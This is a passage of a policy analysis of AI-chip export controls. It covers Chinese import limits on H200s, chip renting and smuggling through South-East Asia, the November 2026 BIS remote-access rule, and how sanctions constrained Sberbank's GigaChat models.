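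The July instructions are more consistent with a government that knew the drawbacks of self-reliance and chose to accept most of them. Chinese chipmakers need customers to find the faults in their software. iFlytek's engineers nearly tripled the Ascend 910B's training efficiency by working with it, and they might never have tried if they could have bought Nvidia's chips. Unlimited H200 imports would take many such customers away from Chinese chipmakers.

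Refusing the chips means giving up a lot of computing power. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 600,000 H200s equal about 790,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei planned to make in 2026. The government's instructions have been less consistent than a deliberate policy should have produced. In January alone, customs refused the H200 and the government then approved 400,000. The internet regulator, customs, the planning agency and the industry ministry all took part in the decisions, and some of the reversals may reflect disagreement among them.

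Bargaining could explain some of the timing. Within months of turning down the H20, Beijing was offered the H200, which is more than six times as powerful by total processing performance (TPP). In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei more than any shipment of Nvidia chips. The January approvals came while Huang was in China. But Beijing admitted only a few H200s once they were available, which suggests that getting a better chip was not its main aim. It may have been holding out for Blackwell or for memory, but it has made no public demand linking the blocked imports to either.

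The fear of remote shut-off has the clearest official statement behind it, the July 2025 summons. The January rule must have added to the suspicion, because it sends every shipment through the United States for testing. Yet the regulator has published no evidence of a back door, and Chinese companies still run large numbers of Nvidia chips. If officials seriously expected Washington to switch off the H200, they would be unlikely to have reserved it for training, where a sudden failure would interrupt a company's most valuable work.

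Fear that the supply will stop is more reasonable than fear of a hidden switch. Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. A developer that had designed its next training run around more H200s would have had to redesign it. Chinese officials could take this as proof that they had been right to push Huawei's chips, although their own import limits had given Nvidia less reason to keep shipping.

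## Rented and smuggled chips, and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers that can't get enough Nvidia chips through official channels have been able to get round the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad or using chips smuggled into China. Most companies regarded renting as legal until November 2026, while smuggling was always a crime. Both routes have reportedly given developers access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally buy.

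### How South-East Asia came to supply China

The 2023 rule's licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad did not cover a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, which could rent its machines to whoever paid. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised cloud companies that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

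In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. At 10 kilowatts per eight-H200 server, 3 gigawatts would power 2.4 million H200s, although much of the capacity presumably houses ordinary servers.

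The Biden administration tried to limit this build-up the same month with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted buyers in 18 allied countries and set a cap for most others. Malaysia and Singapore were among the capped countries. The basic cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies could install more, but those with the broadest approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

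Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, but didn't say what would replace it. According to Mondaq's summary, BIS did warn that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was now a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. It also warned that a foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. The warning might worry a cautious supplier, but it didn't create a general licence requirement for renting chips.

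The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips reached the region more than who could use them. Even so, it would probably have left Chinese developers with much less to rent. The Institute for Progress estimates that these developers will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026, twenty times the rule's basic cap for one country.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but probably preferred other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that BIS could already have restricted foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not, probably because officials did not yet see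 remote access as an imminent threat.

### How much of China's computing power is rented

Analysts usually count computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's. This measure leaves out differences in memory and software.

| Estimate | Rented (H100 equivalents) | Total available to Chinese companies | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
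| Institute for Progress, end of 2027, forecast before the rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about 20% |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | not given | not given | about 30% |

The Institute's totals come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. They match the rounder figures in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, a quarter for 2026 and a third for 2027. The Hutong estimate appears in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

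ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the lowest share, but its estimate of rented chips is slightly higher than the Institute's. The two disagree mainly about how many chips are inside China. ChinaTalk also had to revise its own estimate of the share, which was more than a third in April.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of China's total computing power suggests. They tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power suitable for the most advanced models. In the Institute's forecast, China's total grows by 4.2 million H100 equivalents during 2027, and renting would have provided 1.8 million (43%) of that growth.

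### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. It was once part of a Chinese gaming company and became one of the region's largest buyers of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating.

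The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to be shipped to China. People familiar with the matter made the claim to the Wall Street Journal in November 2026, according to the version of the story carried by the Hindustan Times. Megaspeed has said that it complies with the law, including US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited several of Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that chips had been diverted.

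The allegation remains unproven. The press accounts mention no criminal charge or court finding against Megaspeed. Singh reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put the company on the Entity List. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his links to a former Megaspeed executive and then returned in November 2026, but those links don't show where the chips went.

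The case is hard to judge from outside because smuggling can look like a lawful rental business. In both, a company imports a lot of chips into Malaysia and takes money from Chinese customers. A visit can confirm that a data centre is full of Nvidia chips, but not that every chip the owner bought is there. To check that, investigators would have to compare serial numbers on the racks with Nvidia's sales records.

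Two American prosecutions give a better idea of the scale. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department says that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips, enough to train DeepSeek's V3 in three weeks. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, but not Supermicro itself. They allege that the scheme involved $2.5 billion in servers sold to a company in South-East Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

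Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying documents, and later indicted nine people over the smuggling of Supermicro servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

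Public records document only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, found Chinese purchases of 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2022 to 2025, it found $13.4 million worth of chips shipped by suspicious routes. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so the real trade must be larger. The higher estimates depend on indirect evidence, such as court cases, interviews with traders and gaps between chip sales and known data centres.

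Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims on the basis of the models themselves that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk counts six models from four laboratories in his analysis. If he is right, these companies had access to restricted hardware, but they did not necessarily get it from smugglers. Until November 2026 they could have rented Blackwells in Thailand or Malaysia, and a model trained on rented chips would look the same as one trained on smuggled chips.

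China's computing power is hard to measure because the amounts rented and smuggled are uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one author tried to count chips from every source, while another worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but they would be surprised if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

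Prices are a rough measure of scarcity. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that traders in China were selling racks of eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States. By October 2026 even a server with eight of the older and slower H200s cost about $900,000 on the mainland, while the eight chips alone would cost about $216,000 at the export price.

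Smugglers evidently weren't bringing in enough chips to keep prices down. But the price doesn't show how many they brought in, because demand had also surged and Beijing had limited imports of licensed H200s, a legal alternative. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, but that these fell far short of what developers needed for training.

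### What the new rule requires

BIS announced new restrictions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The published dates differ because they refer to different steps. BIS dated its press release 15 November 2026, and the rule became available for public inspection on the 16th. By its own terms, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published on 19 November.

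The rule has two main controls. The first requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, from which BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify the parties, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS may extend the requirement to more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

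The second control applies to data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the first control but can still fall under the second.

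The limit equals about 760 H100s, which is low for a cloud company. Running 90% of the time at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP a day. At that rate, a developer could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in less than five months, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, would take about 14 months. The limit is stricter for Blackwells because a B300's TPP is based on its speed at 4 bits. About 215 B300s reach the limit of 12 million TPP, but at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for training, they do only two-thirds as much arithmetic as 760 H100s.

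BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. The control also covers indirect access. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), this includes renting to a customer outside China that trains or supplies models for a user in China.

If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even for chips already installed there. Exporters must tell their customers this, and BIS expects them to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before shipping.

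Data centres that already served Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that this passage does not define the "significant volume" of computing power it refers to, though BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December gave the licence deadline as 17 February 2027. Shipments already under way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

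The control on data centres exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, but not systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance, which can keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users. The same chips could also train a language model, so BIS will have to rely heavily on what exporters and operators report about how the chips are used.

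### The legal dispute

BIS now says that supplying chips for Chinese companies to rent on a large scale had been illegal since 2023, because that year's rule covered exports "for an entity" based in China. The wording allows that reading, but the reading is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier behavior. BIS had advised that selling computing power fell outside its rules, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

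If a court accepted BIS's reading, data-centre companies could face penalties for business they had conducted openly for three years. If a court decided that BIS may regulate shipments of chips but not the service of renting them out, the part of the rule that covers chips already installed abroad would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The licence requirement for new chips going to Malaysia would be easier to defend, because BIS has always controlled shipments.

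### The first effects

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the training of the company's next model. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, did not expect much damage to cloud revenue, because the cloud business mainly runs inference. He also says in The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* that Tencent's more efficient models need a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Both statements fit the division of work between Chinese and Nvidia chips that DeepSeek and Chinese officials had already settled on.

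Tencent doesn't seem to be limited by money. It invested 81.4 billion yuan in the three months to September, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned on 19 November that the company might scale back its long-term target for data-centre expansion. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba was still assessing the effects, particularly on its plans abroad. Alibaba and Tencent both expect to rely more on Chinese chips, as Ganglani (2026) also reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

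The clearest early effects were on suppliers and lenders. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. This is probably the financing for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, that the Wall Street Journal reported was under review. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips have suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, according to an analyst at the bank Maybank. These lenders and suppliers acted without waiting for BIS to refuse a licence. A lender whose loan depends on three or four years of rent from ByteDance has good reason to stop as soon as that rent is in doubt.

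Reports of delayed models are harder to interpret. Zhipu, which is state-backed and on the Entity List, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule, and one source said the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay to a model due that month, though it could make the delay longer. If the source is right, Zhipu was probably relying on rented chips abroad. Its place on the Entity List would then have limited Zhipu less than it seemed to, because the list restricts shipments to a company and renting didn't involve any.

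A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. That is a worst case, since BIS reviews applications individually and may approve some. Maybank's analyst expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from rivals like Alibaba that own data centres in China.

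The rule may also strengthen the Chinese government's control over developers. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers reportedly face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Renting chips in Malaysia gave developers an alternative to that queue. Without it, they depend more on whoever allocates Huawei's Ascend chips and approves imports of Nvidia chips. A company with state investors or official favour would presumably get chips more easily than one without.

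### Location checks and customer checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required exported advanced chips to be able to report their location, and Nvidia has developed optional software for this. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, including the signal's travel both ways, can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the signal cannot be sped up to make the chip seem closer.

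Such checks would help detect smuggling. If a company bought 10,000 chips for Malaysia and only 6,000 responded from there, investigators would have reason to look for the other 4,000. But a chip that didn't respond might be switched off, broken or on a private network, and chips sold before the requirement might not support the check. The feature could also reduce Nvidia's legal sales in China, since calls for it had helped prompt the Chinese summons over the H20.

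Location checks can't detect renting, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. To detect it, the authorities need to know who the customer is. ChinaTalk argues that identity checks on cloud customers are worth having even if the government never blocks anyone, because without them nobody can tell how well the controls work. The November rule partly meets this need by requiring exporters to ask data centres about their customers.

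The operator earns money from the customers it checks. An operator that fails to get a licence mainly risks losing future chip supplies, which should worry a growing company more than one that has already bought all the machines it wants. Ownership can also be hard to trace. The Journal's insiders say Chinese companies are already exploring access to American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China, although they doubt this would provide clusters big enough to train new models. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, an omission it expects BIS to clarify.

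ChinaTalk mainly questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, an unusual arrangement for an export control. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and has not said how it will judge them. If it approves most of them, Chinese developers will lose some time and privacy but little computing power.

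### Distillation as a substitute for computing power

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, in which it collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. This avoids much of the computation needed to find good answers by trial and error. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

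Distillation is at best a partial substitute for rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told Voice of America that it mainly helps with post-training and the smaller releases between flagship models. Losing rented chips would most affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give American models a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the Institute attributes the difference to distillation. This may overstate distillation's effect, because better methods and talented engineers could also narrow the gap.

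If the November rule cut Chinese companies off from all their rented computing power, the Institute's forecast for the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100 equivalents to 6 million. Assuming steady growth, China would have reached 6 million around May 2027 without the rule, so the rule would set its computing power back by roughly seven months. ChinaTalk estimates a delay of six months.

The effect on the models would probably be smaller. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if all four count equally, each adds about 3¼ months to the lead. Going from 8.8 million to 6 million is a little over half a doubling, which would add just under two months. On the Institute's figures, stopping distillation completely would set Chinese developers back by more than three times as much. These are national averages, and a company that trains almost entirely on rented chips, as Moonshot may,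 would lose far more than two months.

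## Sberbank under financial sanctions

Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad because they could still pay foreign data centres. Sberbank, the Russian state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models and now calls itself Sber, lost most of its ability to make such payments in 2022. The US Treasury had imposed narrower financial sanctions on the bank in September 2014. Much harsher sanctions began in February 2022, on the same day as the chip controls, so the effects of the controls and the sanctions are hard to separate.

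### What Sber lost in 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of most computers and electronics to Russia and said it would refuse nearly all applications. The same day, the US Treasury cut Sber off from payments through the American financial system (U.S. Treasury, 2022). Nvidia stopped shipping to Russia in March and closed its office there in October.

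On 6 April the U.S. Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber, which held about a third of Russian bank assets, and on 42 subsidiaries, including a hosting company and a computer repair firm. GigaChat's developers work at SaluteDevices, which isn't one of the 42, but the sanctions also cover any company at least half owned by Sber.

*General License No. 22*, issued by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave companies until 13 April to wind down their dealings with Sberbank. Any contract for Nvidia support or American cloud services therefore had to end within a week. RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022) reports that Britain froze Sberbank's assets in the same round. In June the European Union banned the bank from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments.

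Sber kept the machines it already had. Its Christofari supercomputer dates from 2019 and uses Nvidia's V100 chips. Christofari Neo, which uses the newer A100, opened in November 2021, three months before the invasion of Ukraine. Together they had roughly 1,000 V100s and 700 A100s. Sber trained ruGPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter forerunner of GigaChat, for about 45 days on 512 V100s and another 20 days on 200 A100s.

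### The GigaChat models

Sber opened GigaChat to testers in April 2023. It has since published the weights of several versions, all of them mixtures of experts.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | paper of June 2025 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | about 14 trillion |
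| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | not stated |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | not stated |

*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the smallest of these models. In the GigaChat team's tests, its mixture-of-experts design trained twice as fast as ordinary models of around 8 billion parameters. The team found that communication between chips became a bottleneck on clusters of more than 256 chips. It therefore gave each chip more text to process at each step, so that the chips could exchange data while they were still calculating. The paper doesn't name the chips.

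The size of the run follows from the parameters and tokens:

6 × 3.3 billion parameters × 9.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Sber could have trained this model in four weeks on the 700 A100s it owned before the invasion, assuming 40% utilisation and that the chips ran 90% of the time. The paper also gives a total of 8,000 training steps, but at about 16 million tokens per step that would be only 0.13 trillion tokens, so the step count is probably a mistake.

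The Ultra models are a different matter. The only available token count for GigaChat 3 Ultra comes from a software directory, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, which is a weak source. If it is right, the run took

6 × 36 billion parameters × 14 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. The 700 A100s would have needed about 15 months, with no time left for experiments or other models. About 1,100 H100s could have done it in three months.

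### Evidence of newer chips

Sber almost certainly got hold of newer chips after the sanctions of 2022. On MERA, a Russian benchmark site, the GigaChat team's entry for 3.1 Ultra lists 32 H100s as the test hardware. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in the autumn of 2022, so these chips can't have come from a stockpile built before the invasion. However, the entry covers only an evaluation, and the team could have rented the machines or run them outside Russia.

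The number format Sber used is better evidence of which chips it trained on. According to Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the bank trained the model in "native FP8", an 8-bit format, at every stage. The H100 and its successors have built-in support for FP8, but the A100 and V100 don't. Huawei's newest chips also support it, but Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that the bank wasn't using Chinese chips. If both statements are accurate, Sber trained its July 2026 model on American-designed chips that no supplier could lawfully have sent it. The bank has not disclosed how many of these chips it has or where they are.

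The newest model, version 3.5, is also easier to run on scarce hardware. At 8 bits, each parameter is one byte, so 3.1 Ultra fills 702 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* therefore gives launch instructions for 16 chips in two servers. Version 3.5 fills 432 gigabytes and runs on eight chips. It also needs about a quarter as much memory for each token of a conversation, so the same machine can serve more users.

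Sanctions may have prompted the decision to halve the hardware needed for each copy of the model, since a chip shortage is an obvious reason to do so. But the design alone doesn't show this, because every developer wants cheaper inference, and American and Chinese companies have made similar changes.

### How much Sber borrowed from abroad

Sber acknowledges that DeepSeek V3 inspired GigaChat 3 Ultra. The two are close in size, with 37 billion active parameters in DeepSeek's model and 36 billion in Sber's, and they use the same methods for compressing memory and predicting several tokens at once. Sber says in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that it trained its models from scratch, without foreign weights. Version 3.5 makes this claim more credible because Sber replaced part of DeepSeek's attention design with its own and published checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) that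 outsiders can examine.

DeepSeek's publications probably still saved Sber a lot of computing power. DeepSeek had already shown that the design worked, so Sber could presumably skip many smaller experiments. Sber also trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text written by models. Sber's model pages don't name those models. If they included Qwen or DeepSeek, Sber benefited from foreign training runs without using their weights directly. Sber's older chips would have been good enough to generate such text.

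### Supply and repairs

After Western manufacturers left, Russia legalised parallel imports, which bring in goods without the manufacturer's consent. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, of a type that holds eight advanced AI chips. They were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 each, which is close to the normal price. No public evidence links these servers to Sber. If they all held H100s, the shipments included nearly 8,900 of those chips, about eight times as many as GigaChat 3 Ultra needed in the estimate above.

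CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites an estimate by the Russian firm Kodik that parallel imports of AI servers into Russia fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. Kodik may not know about purchases by a state bank, and its method is unclear. If the estimate is right, the whole country's parallel imports for 2026 would fall short of the about 140 servers needed to train one GigaChat 3 Ultra in three months.

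Wary banks, tighter enforcement or the worldwide shortage could explain this decline. The Russian supplier Gigant attributes the shortage to demand for AI, which it says is growing faster than the supply of servers (CNews, *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ*, 2026). Gigant has a commercial interest in saying that servers are scarce, but its claim is consistent with prices in China, where H200 servers tripled in price in the year to October 2026. Russian buyers compete for some of the same smuggled machines.

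Repairs are a separate problem. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reports that without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown can mean replacing a whole system. Companies must then buy spares or accept losing some capacity. This matters most in pre-training. A buyer that keeps one spare server for every ten in use pays 10% more for the same working capacity, before any smuggler's markup.

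Russian chipmakers can't replace the foreign AI chips that export controls restrict. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors in critical infrastructure and state systems because no domestic ones exist, CNews reports. Sber bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, in January 2026 for 27 billion roubles, or $356 million. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* notes that Element mainly makes defence and industrial parts and that Russia hopes to reach 65-nanometre production by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading factories.

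### Gref's hopes for Chinese chips

Gref acknowledged in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. At a conference in September 2026, he said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he expected the gap to last. He blamed the gap on computing capacity, claiming that Chinese companies faced practically no limits on it and that Russia was their equal in every other respect. Executives at Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably dispute the claim about limits, but Chinese developers do have far more chips than Sber.

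Sber's own test results fit the half-year estimate. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026, averages 60.1 across the tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. However, Sber chose the tests and which DeepSeek model to compare against, and DeepSeek had already released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The gap is much larger on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 2, which covers multi-step computer work. GigaChat scores 13.5 on it and DeepSeek scores 29.2.

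Gref told Russian state television during Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that he hoped Sber could gradually move GigaChat to Chinese chips, according to RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat*. He named no supplier or date. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's Ascend 950 as the most likely candidate, in which case Sber would compete with ByteDance and Alibaba for supply. The Chinese government wants those chips for Chinese developers, so Sber would need either to win political favour or to offer a very high price.

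VTB, another Russian state bank under American blocking sanctions, began testing Chinese graphics cards in April 2026 and is building a training cluster at its AI centre in China. VTB says it chose the location because testing and delivering equipment in Russia is difficult. With a cluster in China, the bank does not have to bring accelerators into Russia and can presumably pay in yuan. Sber has not announced anything similar, although one of its senior executives, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in February 2025 that it planned joint AI research with Chinese scientists.

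### What each lever added

If the United States had restricted only chips, Sber would still have turned to intermediaries because Nvidia could not have supplied it directly. But it could also have rented computing power abroad, as Chinese companies did. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, renting 1,100 H100s for three months would have cost under $5 million. Sber could have afforded this, since its 2024 profit was 1.58 trillion roubles, or about $17 billion.

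Blocking sanctions stopped Sberbank from renting computing power from American cloud companies. Providers elsewhere could still serve it without breaking American law if the deal involved no American person or dollar payment. But the US government's threat to cut off foreign banks made such deals risky, and in 2024 Russian importers complained that Chinese banks were delaying or returning their payments. A data centre operator in the Gulf or Kazakhstan would have had to risk its own banking relationships for one customer. These obstacles probably limited GigaChat more than any shortage of cash did.

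Sberbank may have lost less from the blocking sanctions than it seems, because Amazon and Microsoft had already stopped taking new Russian business in March 2022. After that, even a Russian company that wasn't blocked would have needed a foreign subsidiary or a middleman to buy from them.

If the United States had blocked Sber but not restricted chips, American suppliers would still have had to drop the bank. But a distributor in Turkey or the Emirates could have openly bought servers, with the manufacturer's warranty, and sold them to an unblocked Russian company, which could have rented them to Sber. The chip controls made that whole supply chain illegal, so they probably account for most of the extra delay and the lack of repairs. Payment problems raise the price further, but Sber can deal with them better than most sanctioned buyers because it is a bank with a branch in India that settles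 trade in roubles and rupees.

### Yandex and SenseTime

Yandex, the private company that runs Russia's largest search engine, is the closest comparison to Sberbank. The chip controls also applied to Yandex, but neither the United States nor the European Union blocked the company in 2022. The EU sanctioned its founder, Arkady Volozh, from June 2022 until March 2024. Yandex also started with more hardware than Sberbank. The three supercomputers it had built by late 2021 contained nearly 3,800 A100s.

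Blocking sanctions seem to have added fairly little to the chip controls' effect on Sber's access to training hardware. If they were the main obstacle to training, Yandex should have pulled ahead of Sber. Instead, Yandex started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 for YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, while Sber went on to train a far larger model from scratch. The comparison is rough because Sber has much more money and a state owner that wants a Russian model, while Yandex may have decided that starting from Qwen was better value.

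Yandex engineers could buy Nvidia's best chips once they worked outside Russia. By November 2023, Yandex's Dutch parent company had used H100s to build a supercomputer in Finland that ranked 16th in the world. The parent sold the Russian business in July 2024 and renamed itself Nebius, and Nvidia invested in it that December.

SenseTime, the Chinese facial-recognition company, faced a much weaker financial measure, an investment ban imposed in December 2021. When it relaunched its Hong Kong listing that month, nine main investors, several of them state-backed, committed $511 million, up from $450 million before the ban. It raised about $740 million in total. SenseTime reported owning 27,000 graphics processors in April 2023 and 45,000 a year later, even though it had also been on the Entity List since 2019.

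The ban therefore seems to have changed who financed SenseTime far more than what it could train. It may still have raised the cost of later funding. SenseTime's shares lost almost half their value in one day in June 2022, when early investors became free to sell. But the company was also losing money, and the ban can't explain the timing.

### Chips, money, staff or priorities

Sber evidently wasn't short of money overall. The $356 million it paid for its stake in Element would have bought nearly 9,000 H100s at $40,000 each, which allows for a markup. Either Sber couldn't find that many chips for sale, or it thought a stake in a Russian manufacturer was more useful. Its accounts don't show which, because a purchase that fails for lack of a seller or a willing bank may not appear in them.

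A staff shortage is harder to rule out as a constraint. Russia's digital minister estimated in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year. Gref says Russia lags only in capacity, but as head of a state bank he has good reason to blame foreign sanctions before emigration or his own spending decisions. Sber's success in training the Ultra models shows that it kept enough skilled engineers for a large run, but not how many experiments they had to give up or whether a shortage of chips or of people was the reason.

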